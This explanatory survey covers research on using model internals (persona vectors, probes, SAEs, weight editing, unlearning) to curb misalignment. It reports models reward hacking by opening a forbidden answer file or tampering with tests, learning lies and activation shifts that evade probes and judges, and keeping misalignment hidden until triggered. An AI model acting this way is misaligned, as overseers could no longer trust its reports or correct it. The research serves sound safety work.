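Preventative steering was the best at preventing broad misalignment, especially in the larger model. But it failed badly in reinforcement learning, where the model has to produce good answers itself before training can reward them. With steering at a fifth of the strength, the model stayed at 66%, so it learned nothing. The drift penalty stopped the model from learning almost anything when it was taught arithmetic with the meanings of the operators swapped, a task the other methods barely affected.

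Kaczér and colleagues rate a method higher if the model still learns the narrow bad behaviour, which stands in for whatever a customer wants to teach. By that standard, selected harmless data is the best method overall, and they recommend it. Someone who doesn't want the model to learn bad medical advice at all might prefer steering. Kaczér and colleagues also tested a penalty on how far the activations moved from the original model's in any direction, and it had almost no effect. Acting on activations is therefore not enough by itself, and success seems to depend on knowing which direction matters.

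They didn't test filtering the bad answers out of the training data. Chua and colleagues, who built the legal, medical and security sets, had discarded any bad answer that two other language models failed to classify as dangerous, so a language-model judge could probably have caught most of what remained. For data like this, filtering may be the simplest defence, provided the developer can do without the examples.

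Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, object to tests in which the trait to keep is a narrow version of the unwanted one, because any method that limits generalisation then looks good. Their nine experiments used training data containing two traits that both generalise, such as answering in French and giving dangerous advice. Among the existing methods, inoculation prompting and preventative steering best balanced suppressing one trait with keeping the other. CAFT and the drift penalty did worse on average, with the drift penalty last.

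Riché and colleagues' own method did even better. They train a LoRA adapter on the unwanted trait alone, attach it while a second adapter learns from the real data, and then remove the first. The first adapter serves the same purpose as the persona vector but doesn't require finding a direction in the activations. The confidence intervals are wide, so the size of the improvement is uncertain, and the researchers were testing a method they had invented.

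Using internals had a clearer advantage over prompting in three experiments where no prompt could produce the unwanted trait. The traits were use of a cipher the model didn't know, hate speech it refused to write, and sycophancy in a base model that followed instructions poorly. Inoculation prompting was among the weakest methods in these experiments. Preventative steering worked in two of them, and the adapters worked in all three.

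Inoculation prompting has a better record than preventative steering in a laboratory's own training. Riché and colleagues cite a 2025 report by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, which found that it reduced emergent misalignment from reward hacking by 75 to 90% in production reinforcement learning. The tests of preventative steering described here all used open models, and the method collapsed in Kaczér and colleagues' mathematics experiment, which is a reason to be cautious about using it in that kind of training.

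### Misalignment that waits for a trigger

A model can pass an ordinary test and still misbehave when something in the prompt resembles its training. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the inoculation prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The models showed misalignment even under harmless system prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". Hidden misalignment can also remain when harmless data is mixed into the training set or used for fine-tuning afterwards. The quick repair of GPT-4o may therefore have left some misalignment that the tests missed.

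Activations can help find these triggers. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that a prompt is more likely to bring back the suppressed behaviour if it puts the model in a state close to the one the inoculation prompt produced. This similarity predicted a trigger's strength better than comparisons of the text alone.

Preventative steering might leave fewer triggers than inoculation, since its training data contains no special prompt. *Preventative steering has advantages over inoculation* (Samyani et al., 2026) found this in some experiments. But it measured emergent misalignment with only eight questions, and a commenter pointed out that the undefended models were misaligned only 1.4% and 2.6% of the time. With rates that low, the experiments provide little evidence about which method prevents misalignment better. In a small model,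 steering reduced sycophancy more than inoculation did, but only when the vector came from prompts close to the training task.

### Does the trait need a name?

A developer can't extract a persona vector for a trait she hasn't thought of, so projection filters and preventative steering depend on her naming the trait first. Inoculation prompts and adapters have the same limitation. A drift penalty or a supply of harmless data doesn't, which gives these black-box methods an advantage against traits she didn't anticipate.

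Teaching a model one broad term may be enough to help it resist learning related faults. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), models learned a new word for unsafe behaviour between pretraining and fine-tuning. Those that learned it from examples of misuse or rogue behaviour also resisted later training on risky advice. The version with the widest range of examples had a misalignment rate of 17% outside the field used in fine-tuning, compared with 41% without the word. Ordinary inoculation prompting did about as well outside that field and better within it.

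SAEs come closest to finding a trait that nobody has named. Wang and colleagues repeated their search using only the fine-tuning data, without the prompts designed to reveal misalignment. The toxic persona and three features for sarcasm were still among the 100 features whose activity had risen most. An auditor could read the texts that activate those 100 features, notice that one represents a villain, and remove it with CAFT or build a persona vector for it. But the researchers acknowledge that their search was easier because they already knew that their models were misaligned and roughly what to look for. More encouragingly, the toxic persona was also more active in a model they had trained to cheat on programming tasks, even though that model scored 0% on their main misalignment test.

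## Can a model be trained on signals from its own internals?

Data filters and persona vectors suit fine-tuning on examples collected beforehand. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own examples during training, so the developer can't filter them in advance. Preventative steering also performed poorly in Kaczér and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiment on mathematics. But the developer can run her flattery probe on each reply and include the score in the reward.

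### Putting a probe in the reward

The simplest method subtracts the probe's score from the reward that the task already gives:

R = task reward − λ × probe score

The constant λ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose the task reward is a customer's rating, and the model writes two replies to the same question. The flattering one has a rating of 0.9 and a probe score of 0.8, and the plain one has a rating of 0.7 and a probe score of 0.1. With λ = 0.5, the flattering reply gets 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 and the plain one gets 0.7 − 0.05 = 0.65, so training makes the plain reply more likely. With λ = 0.2, the rewards are 0.74 and 0.68, so training still favors the flattering reply. To encourage a trait, the developer adds the probe score instead of subtracting it.

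### Which model does the probe read?

The average penalty can fall because the model writes fewer flattering replies, or because it writes the same replies with different activations that no longer trigger the probe. How easily the second happens depends on which model's activations the probe reads.

If the score is computed from the activations of a frozen copy of the model, saved before training, the same reply always gets the same score, so only a change in the text can lower the penalty. If it is computed from the model being trained, the activations change with every update, and the score of an identical reply can change too. The risk that training lowers the score without changing the text is greatest when gradients flow through the score, because the optimiser then adjusts the weights directly to lower it. The developer can block this by treating the score as a plain number that no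 gradients pass through. Each update then directly changes only how likely each reply is, although the activations still shift as a result.

Probing the model being trained takes less compute than probing a frozen copy, because the model computes its activations anyway, while the copy has to process every reply again. Probing a frozen copy also loses part of the appeal of probes, because it can't detect anything that the trained model represents internally but doesn't write down. The copy receives only the text that the trained model wrote, so the probe works like a text classifier built from a language model's activations.

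### Rewards for correcting false claims

Much of the evidence on probe rewards comes from Goodfire. The company rents its interpretability tools to other AI companies, as Booth reports in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*, so it has a commercial interest in the results.

*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) used probes to reduce hallucination in Google's Gemma 3 12B. Gemma answered questions that call for long factual replies, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model with web search, labelled the claims as supported or not. The researchers trained probes on Gemma's activations to reproduce these labels. When a probe flagged a claim, the system prompted Gemma to keep, retract or correct it. Two more probes scored the retractions and corrections using activations from a frozen copy of Gemma, and reinforcement learning made the high-scoring ones more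 likely.

The main result is a 58% reduction in hallucinations, but only 10 of those percentage points come from the trained model making fewer false claims unaided. Another 35 come from inserting corrections while the model is still writing, which makes the rest of the answer more accurate, and 13 come from the corrections themselves. The system also generates 32 candidates for each correction and uses the probes to choose among them. With the same monitor and inserted corrections, the untrained model reduced hallucinations by about 31%. Most of the benefit therefore requires running the probes after training as well as during it.

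The trained model made about as many factual claims as before, so it hadn't simply become vaguer. Its MMLU score fell from 69.2 to 67.2, and its scores on other benchmarks barely changed. Gemini supplied the probes' training labels and graded the final answers, so any systematic errors it makes could affect both.

### A signal for cheating

Reward hacking is harder to correct than an ordinary error because the reward reinforces it. In *Models know when they're reward hacking* (17 September 2026), Goodfire researchers looked for an internal signal that accompanies it by computing a difference-of-means direction from simple synthetic coding examples. The internet passages that strongly activated this direction included discussions of Goodhart's law and of a machine-learning system caught cheating.

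Goodfire reports reward hacking in 50 to 96% of attempts, across three capable open models and three benchmarks. These figures depend on a broad definition, whose examples include copying a remembered solution, recognising an evaluation and reasoning about hidden tests. A stricter count might leave out the last two. Goodfire also says that its probes caught cases that language models reading the chain of thought had missed. A developer could use such a probe to tell when to pause a training run or to find a faulty task, without putting it in the reward.

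### The forbidden answer file

In November, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, included a signal from the model's internals in the reward. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on puzzles in which it had to combine given numbers to reach a target. The prompt gave a range containing the target, and the exact target was in a separate file that they told the model not to open. A correct answer earned the full reward on the first attempt and slightly less with each further attempt, so the model could increase its reward by opening the file.

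Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the share of attempts in which the model peeked rose from about 15% to 100% within ten updates, and honest solving fell to zero. The researchers then took each attempt's highest projection on a cheating direction, compared it with those of the other attempts in its group, and subtracted the result from the reward. Peeking fell to nearly zero within about ten updates, and the model eventually solved 96 to 98% of the puzzles honestly. Using a random direction had no such effect. Discarding the attempts in which the model opened the file, which requires no access to activations, worked in only one of three runs.

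These comparisons left out a simpler method. Opening a forbidden file leaves a record, so a developer could subtract a fixed amount from the reward whenever it happens. The result shows that a probe can stop cheating, but not that one was necessary for this task. The honest scores also need careful interpretation, because the target was always the lowest number in the stated range, and a model could learn that pattern and answer correctly without opening the file.

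The researchers then gave the trained models chess puzzles, again with a forbidden file containing the answer. The model trained without a penalty peeked 99% of the time, compared with 30% before any training. The models trained with a penalty peeked at most 0.4% of the time. They solved 48 to 60% of the puzzles honestly when the probe had read their own activations, and 71% when it had read those of a larger, frozen model, Qwen3.6-35B. None of the models had trained on chess, so the effect of the training did transfer to a new task, but the temptation was almost the same in both tasks.

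According to Booth, the tested models are roughly 1/300 the size of frontier systems. Fel expects larger models to represent concepts more cleanly, which would make the signals easier to read. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Boston University, told Booth that the method "could be a breakthrough", though its practical use will depend on whether the gains justify the work of identifying and interpreting the patterns.

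### Penalising what an output depends on

The November paper also tested sycophancy and medical images, using a different penalty. Here the researchers wanted to stop the model from basing its output on a concept, even if it still represented the concept. For an output score s and a unit direction v, the most successful version penalises the average of

((rate of change of s along v) × (h·v))²

If moving along v doesn't change the output, the first factor is zero, so the penalty is zero however large the projection is. For example, a model that screens job applications could represent an applicant's gender without penalty, but would lose reward if that representation affected the score.

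The sycophancy experiments used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pre-written pairs of preferred and rejected replies. This training makes the open model OLMo 3 7B more likely to abandon its answer to a factual question when the user objects, even though a language model judged fewer than 1% of the training replies to be sycophantic. Filtering the data, inoculation prompting and adjusting the reward for individual examples did no better than training more gently, which also reduces useful learning. The new penalty kept sycophancy at about its level before training and preserved most of the improvement on other benchmarks. It also worked in models with 13 and 32 billion parameters.

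This result suggests a limit to probe rewards. A probe can lower the reward for a flattering reply only if the flattery is detectable in that individual reply, but here the model seems to have learned flattery from a pattern across many pairs.

The medical test used a classifier trained to detect a collapsed lung on chest X-rays. In the training images, every patient with the condition had a chest drain, the tube doctors use to treat it, and no other patient did. The classifier could therefore succeed by detecting the tube. The researchers measured its accuracy separately for each combination of condition and drain. Its lowest accuracy across the four groups was 33.3%, compared with 56.0% when it was trained on balanced data. Several versions of a method that penalises reliance on features an AI agent had picked out as irrelevant matched or exceeded 56.0%. But each group contained only 25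 test patients, and 56% is still poor accuracy for a diagnosis.

### Honesty or evasion

The main objection to all these methods is that the penalty may remove the signal without changing the behaviour. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (2025) describes this as a case of Goodhart's law and notes that Zvi Mowshowitz has called training against interpretability tools "The Most Forbidden Technique". A model that flatters users without activating the flattery probe would be worse than one whose flattery the probe detects, because the developer would believe she had fixed the problem.

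Cundy and Gleave (2025) tested when this happens in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*. They built 65,000 examples in which a model could answer a question truthfully or contradict information it had been given. A probe helped label the answers. A truthful answer scored 1 point, a lie the probe missed scored 2, and a lie it caught scored −1. This imitates a company whose cheaper reviewers prefer a pleasing lie unless a lie detector flags it.

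If the probe catches a share d of lies, and the model can't tell which ones, then

average reward for lying = 2(1 − d) − d = 2 − 3d

This is below the 1 point for honesty whenever d is more than a third. A probe that catches 60% of lies should therefore discourage lying, which would earn only 0.2 points on average. But when Cundy and Gleave trained models with GRPO, which has the model write several answers to each question and reinforces the better ones, the models lied more than 85% of the time if the probe caught less than about 70% of lies. They had learned to tell the kind of lie that the probe missed. The calculation is only a guide, since a separate reward model had to learn the scores from the labels.

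Training with probes that caught more than about 90% of lies generally produced honest models. A stronger penalty for drifting from the original model did too, even with a weaker probe. With DPO, the lying rate stayed below 25% at realistic detection rates. DPO trains only on existing answers, so the model can't generate new lies during training and learn which ones evade the probe.

Cundy and Gleave used a single dataset and small models that earlier training had already made fairly honest, and anyone with the background information could check the lies. They also doubt that a strong drift penalty is practical for frontier models, whose developers have been reducing that penalty. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2025), from FAR.AI, where both researchers work, says that lie detectors might eventually help make models honest, but that the research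 "is not there yet".

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, provide independent evidence that the pattern of a monitor's mistakes matters. They trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a loophole that let it tamper with the tests. In most runs, penalties from a probe or a language-model judge failed to stop the cheating. They then simulated monitors that made mistakes at random. A simulated monitor with 70% accuracy worked at least as well as real monitors whose accuracy before training was 70% or higher, because a model can't learn to predict random errors and exploit them as it can a systematic blind spot.

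The model also has to be able to earn reward honestly. Without a monitor, every run on harder problems ended in cheating, compared with 60% of runs on easier ones. In an essay, Goodfire similarly argues that many attempts to shape training fail because they work against what the training process teaches. In Goodfire's own puzzle task, the model could earn the full reward honestly once it had learned the pattern, which may be one reason the penalty worked so well.

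### Can a new probe recover the signal?

Fel responds that a signal the original probe can no longer detect isn't necessarily lost, because researchers can train a new probe on the changed model. Fel and colleagues tested this on the number puzzles, using a measure of accuracy where guessing scores 0.5. The original probe fell from 0.98 to 0.57 when gradients flowed through the score, but stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 when they didn't. A new linear probe reached 0.97 or 0.98 in every case.

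For these figures, the researchers ran attempts written by the original model through the trained models and checked whether a probe could still recognise the forbidden step. The results show that the trained models still represent cheating when they process the original model's cheating, but not that a new probe would catch a trained model's own concealed cheating, which is the case that worries critics. Testing that would require a model that had learned to evade the probe and kept cheating, along with reliable labels for what it did.

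Training a new probe also requires labelled examples of the behaviour. The developer has some for flattery, but if her model learned an unfamiliar kind of deception, she might have no examples of it and no reason to suspect that her old probe had failed.

A linear probe can also miss information that a model still encodes. In an experiment with bird photographs, researchers removed the background's linear signal from a middle layer of an image model during training. A new linear probe on that layer did little better than chance, but a nonlinear probe recovered the background almost perfectly, and linear probes worked again two layers later. In a small artificial network, when the researchers recalculated and removed the unwanted direction at least once every ten training steps, the network learned to encode the information nonlinearly and used it as successfully as before. Recalibrating a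 probe to check a finished model is therefore safer than repeatedly recalibrating the one that supplies the penalty.

The distinction between live and frozen models also offers less protection than one might hope. Wong and colleagues read the probe from the model in training and used its score only as an ordinary reward penalty. The model first learned to cheat in ways the probe already missed. Later, its activations also changed so that the probe gave lower scores to the same text. Probes trained on examples from the task suppressed the cheating, but the activations still shifted in new runs. Dropping flagged attempts from the training data, with no penalty, prevented the shift, though some models still learned to cheat in ways the probe had never detected.

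### Judges that read the output

The obvious black-box alternative, a language model that reads and scores each reply, has the same basic weakness. In the programming task, models learned to write replies that misled both the judge used in training and other judges that weren't. The original judge's accuracy fell by 43%, and that of three others by 30 to 34%. More capable judges lost less accuracy, although all of them had been about equally accurate before training.

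Wong and colleagues then improved both kinds of monitor by making them more sensitive, adding easier problems, using a stronger judge, and replacing the probe's penalty with dropping flagged replies. In a medical chat task, where the model could gain by agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis, the probe reduced sycophancy by 22.4 percentage points and the judge by 23.2. Both results matched a model trained without the loophole, so for a fault like sycophancy, a developer has no strong reason to prefer a probe unless it is cheaper. In a biography-writing task, where the loophole rewarded extra detail even if it was false, the judge reduced the problem by 86.2 points and the probe by only 9. The probe caught only about 30% of the false biographies that appeared during training.

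Training on internal signals may well be cheaper. Prasad and colleagues spent about $3,800 on rewards for their first 300 training steps, and estimate that using Gemini with web search instead would have cost about $344,000. They also asked Gemma itself to grade corrections in words, and their probes did nearly 15 percentage points better at choosing the best of 256 corrections. This is good evidence that a model's activations can contain information that is missing from its grades, though the test involved choosing between finished corrections, not training. The probes also had the advantage of being trained on Gemini's labels.

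In another experiment, Fel and colleagues took the entire reward from a harmfulness direction in a frozen copy of the model. In Mistral 7B, this reduced a harmfulness score from 0.70 to 0.01, while two methods based on a judge reached 0.25 and 0.27. But the judge only ranked replies or chose between them, and never served as a live reward. The models trained on the direction also refused 14 to 20% of safe requests, more than the judge-trained versions of Mistral did. Freezing the copy kept training from altering the direction, but the model could still learn to produce useless text that scored well. With longer training, some answers turned into moralising passages or repeated refusals, which the frozen copy scored as harmless.

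Even a better judge can't detect something that a model never expresses in its output. FAR.AI demonstrated a related problem with a model trained to use the word "incidentally" in every physics answer and to deny having any hidden goal. Close questioning didn't reveal the goal. A probe on the live model might detect it, but a probe on a frozen copy would have the same limit as the judge.

### Keeping a test set

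Some researchers would keep interpretability out of training even if it often worked. Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the study with Wong, describes what he considers their strongest argument in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026). Developers need to audit a finished model with some method that training hasn't optimised against, much as a teacher keeps the exam questions out of the homework. If companies train on probes to make their models more capable, they could damage the tools that auditors need to detect lies or scheming.

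Nanda nonetheless defends the research. He sees no fundamental reason to accept training on behaviour but forbid training on internals, and thinks the answer depends on facts nobody knows yet. Judges can also lose accuracy when developers train against them, so avoiding probes doesn't guarantee a reliable audit.

In their harmfulness experiments, Fel and colleagues found that training on one probe can make another probe, kept for the audit, less accurate when both read the same model. When they applied a penalty at layer 19 and let gradients flow through it, the original probes lost accuracy from about the sixth layer onward. When the reward came from a frozen copy instead, the original probes in the Llama model stayed within 0.03 of a comparison model at every layer, while those in Mistral's last few layers lost more. They leave open whether these favourable results would hold in a frontier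 model or over a much longer training run.

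## Can knowledge be edited or removed in the weights?

When a developer trains a model on a reward, she scores its replies and an optimiser determines which weights to change. She could instead find the weights that hold a piece of knowledge and edit them directly. This would suit a model that has one fact wrong or contains knowledge it should not have.

### A layer as a memory

The best-known method is Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME, which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, built on Geva and colleagues' view of feed-forward blocks as key-value memories. Each block has two weight matrices. The first, followed by a simple nonlinear step, turns a token's activation into a list of numbers called a key, k. The second matrix, W, turns the key into the value that the block adds to the residual stream:

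v = Wk

When a model processes "Space Needle", the key should identify the tower and the value should carry its properties, such as being in Seattle. To change the fact, an engineer edits the weight matrix W so that the same key retrieves a different value.

She first has to choose a block. Meng and colleagues used causal tracing, which runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". In the first run, they record every activation while the model predicts "Seattle". In the second, they add random noise to the tokens of the subject, "Space Needle", and the model usually loses the answer. In the third, they add the same noise but restore one activation to its recorded value. The tracing effect is

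effect = p(Seattle, with noise and one activation restored) − p(Seattle, with noise)

A large effect means that the restored activation carried information about the answer. Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single activation at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, restoring the output of feed-forward blocks recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention blocks. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward blocks in the middle layers look up a subject's properties as the model processes the end of its name, and that attention later copies those properties to the position where the model predicts the next word.

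### Moving the Space Needle to Paris

To edit the fact, ROME first needs the tower's key. The researchers run the model on 50 short random texts that each end in "Space Needle" and average the keys at the last token, which gives k\*. They then look for a value v\* that makes the model answer "Paris". An optimiser adjusts the block's output at that token, with a penalty for changing what the model predicts after "Space Needle is a", so that the tower remains a tower. Finally, they change the matrix:

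W' = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ

Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)·k\*)

Λ is the difference between the wanted value and the present one, rescaled so that W'k\* is exactly v\*. The matrix C records how keys vary in a sample of Wikipedia text, and using its inverse keeps the edit away from directions that ordinary keys use heavily. The added matrix is a single column multiplied by a single row, so it has rank one. For any other key k, the block now returns

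W'k = Wk + Λ((C⁻¹k\*)·k)

Suppose each key and each value has only two numbers, and C is the identity matrix, so it has no effect. The Space Needle's key is (1, 0), a value of (3, 0) means Seattle, and (0, 3) means Paris. Then Λ is (−3, 3), and the edit changes the Space Needle's value from (3, 0) to (0, 3). Pike Place Market, also in Seattle, has the key (0.1, 1). Its overlap with the Space Needle's key is 0.1, so its value changes by a tenth as much, from (3, 0) to (2.7, 0.3), and the model still places the market in Seattle.

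Meng and colleagues tested ROME on thousands of false statements, such as "Pierre Curie's area of work is medicine". For the edited fact and its paraphrases, they counted how often the model rated the new answer as more probable than the true one. For similar subjects, which the edit should leave alone, they counted how often it still preferred the true answer. These are the results for GPT-2 XL:

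| Method | Edited fact | Paraphrases | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

ROME clearly beat this black-box baseline, but the baseline was narrow. Each fine-tuning run used a single statement, while a developer could also train on paraphrases and on facts about similar subjects. In another comparison, 15 volunteers tended to find ROME's text more consistent with the new fact than text from the limited fine-tuning, but somewhat less fluent.

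### Does it matter where the fact was?

Meng and colleagues took the success of these edits as evidence that they understood where the model stores facts. On average, edits generalised best at the middle layers, where tracing effects were also high. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) checked whether edits to individual facts also work best at the layers where tracing effects are high. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, completes correctly, then edited each fact at several layers.

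The layer where tracing located a fact barely predicted where an edit would work. At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, edits were very slightly less successful for facts with a strong tracing effect there (a correlation of −0.13), and at most layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. Edits within layers 4 to 9 changed many facts that tracing had placed outside those layers.

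ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer except the last, which may have left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues found much the same with other editing methods, stricter measures of success and a second model. They also tried tasks where the location of a fact seems more relevant, such as erasing it or making the model more confident of it. Tracing never explained more than an extra 3.2% of the variation. They suggest that a fact could be stored in many layers other than the ones that happen to store it. Information may build up over many layers, so that an edit at one can override what the others add.

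Understanding the model still helped in developing ROME. The formula came from the idea of a key-value memory, and tracing drew attention to the last token of the subject, where edits work better on average than at other tokens. But tracing didn't show which layer to edit for a given fact, and the researchers could have found a good default by trying a few layers and keeping the best. The result also weakens a common way of confirming a localisation claim. If an edit works at layer 6 whether or not tracing finds the fact there, its success isn't evidence that the fact was there.

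These experiments used short English statements and models with at most 6 billion parameters, so tracing might be a better guide for other kinds of knowledge. Some people skip tracing in practice. For example, *CounterMoral* (2026), which applies editing to moral judgements, used ROME at a software library's default layer. *Consistency-Aware Editing for Entity-level Unlearning in Language Models* (2026), which aims to remove what a model knows about a whole entity, traced 100 entities and again found that feed-forward blocks mattered more than attention. That supports editing feed-forward blocks, but it doesn't show which layer to edit.

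The neuron study by Shone and Dunlap also suggests that facts are spread out. They usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong, although those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. An engineer may therefore be able to understand how a model recalls a fact without finding a single place to remove it.

### Implied facts and repeated edits

An edit to one statement doesn't change everything that follows from it. After an edit that moves the Space Needle to Paris, a model may still name it as a Seattle landmark, because ROME edits work only in one direction. The memory formula helps explain this, since a question about Seattle's landmarks doesn't contain the words "Space Needle", so the model never computes the key that retrieves the new value. Meng and colleagues say that changing both directions takes two edits.

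An edited model may also make up details that the edit didn't specify. After an edit changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine. This is consistent with the edit, but it would be false even if Curie had worked in medicine.

Repeated edits cause a different problem. Suppose the engineer next edits the model to place Pike Place Market in Rome. The keys of the market and the tower overlap slightly, so the second edit also shifts the tower's value. One small shift does little harm, but after thousands of edits the shifts can add up, both in facts she has edited and in facts she didn't mean to change. Meng and colleagues presented ROME, which edits one fact at a time, as a tool for studying how models store knowledge. Their follow-up method, MEMIT, can insert many facts at once and spreads the changes over several layers.

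The formula also suggests a remedy, which is to choose an update whose row is perpendicular to the keys of facts worth keeping. Those facts then don't change at all, but each protected key leaves less room for new edits. Orgad and colleagues list several newer editors built on the memory idea, including one from 2025 by Fang and colleagues, and others built on SAEs. They consider such targeted edits one of the most actionable results of interpretability, because they take little compute and can spare a developer from retraining a model. But they also describe them as "not yet fully practical".

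Someone could also use an editing method to plant misinformation in a model before sharing it, as Meng and colleagues warn. A rank-one change is simple, which may help an auditor. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses the pattern that ROME leaves in a matrix to identify which layer someone edited and which kind of relation they changed.

### Editing a fact or supplying it

If the developer's company moves its head office, she can edit the old address in the weights. She can instead put the new address in the prompt, or use retrieval, in which the system searches a collection of documents and adds the relevant passages to the prompt. Meng and colleagues compared ROME mainly with fine-tuning and other weight editors, so their results don't show whether ROME would work better than putting the new address in the prompt.

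For most facts, supplying the text looks like the better choice. She can correct a document or undo the correction in a minute, and a thousand new facts can't interfere with one another in the weights. The model also processes the statement together with the question, so it can work out consequences that an edit would miss, such as whether the office is now in a different time zone. The drawbacks are that prompts get longer and the search may miss the right document. The model may also answer from its training instead of the text.

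Unlike a prompt, though, an edit stays in every copy of the weights, which matters most for hazardous knowledge. A company can prompt its chatbot not to discuss how to make a virus more transmissible, but anyone who runs the same weights can leave out that prompt.

### Unlearning by disrupting activations

Unlearning tries to remove a whole subject from a trained model while preserving the rest of its knowledge. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) measures this with 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions exclude sensitive information, so they measure hazardous knowledge indirectly, by testing knowledge close to it. After unlearning, a model should do little better than chance on these questions, but as well as before on ordinary questions about the same fields.

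The same paper introduced an unlearning method called RMU, which trains the model to have meaningless activations on hazardous text:

loss = ‖h(hazardous) − cu‖² + α‖h(harmless) − h₀(harmless)‖²

Here u is a fixed random direction, c sets how far to push along it, and h₀ is the original model's activation. The first term moves the activations for hazardous text towards cu, so that later layers receive little usable information. The second keeps the activations for harmless text close to h₀, and α sets the balance between the two terms. RMU acts on activations without requiring anyone to know what they represent.

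Disrupting the entire activation is an imprecise way to remove one subject. *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (2025) calls earlier unlearning methods too coarse because they also affect knowledge outside the target. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) says that nobody can see what such training has done. An interpretable method could give more confidence that the knowledge has been removed rather than suppressed. The 2024 paper made an early attempt at this by changing the strengths of SAE features at run time. According to a summary from MATS, an AI alignment research programme, the method could unlearn several topics at once, but its side effects were at least as large as RMU's.

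### Removing chosen features

Anyone running a model can leave out a run-time change as easily as a prompt, so in 2025 researchers began using SAEs to decide which changes to make to the weights. PISCES uses an SAE to break down the second matrix of a feed-forward block, then edits the parts that match features a person has picked. *CRISP* (Ashuach, Arad and colleagues, 2025) selects the features automatically and removes them by fine-tuning.

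CRISP runs the model on hazardous and harmless texts from the same field. For biology, these were abstracts about expert-level virology and abstracts about general biology. It computes two numbers for each SAE feature:

count difference = tokens where it is active in hazardous texts − tokens where it is active in harmless texts

activity ratio = total activity in hazardous texts / total activity in harmless texts

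It takes the features with the largest count differences and keeps those whose ratio is above a threshold. A feature for "cell" would probably fail because it is active in both sets, while a feature for how viruses infect a host might pass. The researchers then train a LoRA adapter with a loss that has three parts:

loss = α × (activity of the chosen features on hazardous text) + β × (change in activations on harmless text) + γ × (change in activations on sample sentences about the field)

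The last part is there to keep the model's writing fluent when the subject comes up. On Llama 3.1 8B, CRISP did better than RMU and than ELM, a method that trains the model to treat the dangerous concept as if it were a harmless one:

| Model | Hazardous biology | Ordinary biology | MMLU | Fluency, out of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.3% | 76.8% | 61.2% | 1.24 |
| CRISP | 30.9% | 74.1% | 60.3% | 0.77 |
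| RMU | 34.5% | 67.8% | 59.5% | 0.56 |
| ELM | 41.4% | 62.2% | 55.3% | 0.25 |

Guessing would score about 25%. All three methods removed much of the model's ability to answer the hazardous questions. CRISP did the least damage to ordinary biology, but fluency on biological topics still fell by more than a third. In the smaller Gemma 2 2B, RMU brought the hazardous score slightly lower than CRISP did, but lowered the ordinary biology score by 6.5 points, compared with less than one point for CRISP.

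The benefit was less clear for cybersecurity. Ashuach and colleagues combine all their measures, including success at unlearning, into one score. In Gemma, CRISP scored highest of the three methods at 49.0, but the unedited model scored 52.6, so by this measure all three methods made the model worse.

Suppressing a feature can also change a model's output without removing the underlying knowledge. In *Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow*, researchers switched off a single feature for French in Google's Gemma 3. The model stopped writing French but still understood it, and its MMLU score stayed about the same. CRISP suppresses many features and trains the change into the weights, so the French result may not apply to it. But a model could score low on hazardous questions for the same reason, with the knowledge still in its weights.

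### Do unlearned models still know?

Shone and Dunlap tested whether 23 public models still had knowledge that other researchers had tried to remove through unlearning (reported in Infobae's *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento*, 2026). They used the cybersecurity part of WMDP, which has 1,987 questions. On the standard version of the test, the models' accuracy had dropped towards chance while their general performance held up, so the unlearning appeared to have worked.

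The researchers then compared the probability each model assigned to the text of each possible answer. In 14 of the 23 models, the correct answer was still the most probable for most of the questions the original model had answered correctly. This would be unlikely if those models had lost the knowledge.

The activity of individual neurons helped explain the low scores. The methods that did best on the standard test worked like a backdoor, a hidden response to a particular kind of input. After unlearning, some neurons were 20 to 100 times more active on text about cybersecurity but stayed weak on other text. Their output added noise that disrupted the answer but left the knowledge in place. With other methods, including one that trains the model to make the unwanted text less probable, the models seemed to compute the answer in the middle layers and suppress it near the end. The damage from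 these methods spread to text unrelated to cybersecurity.

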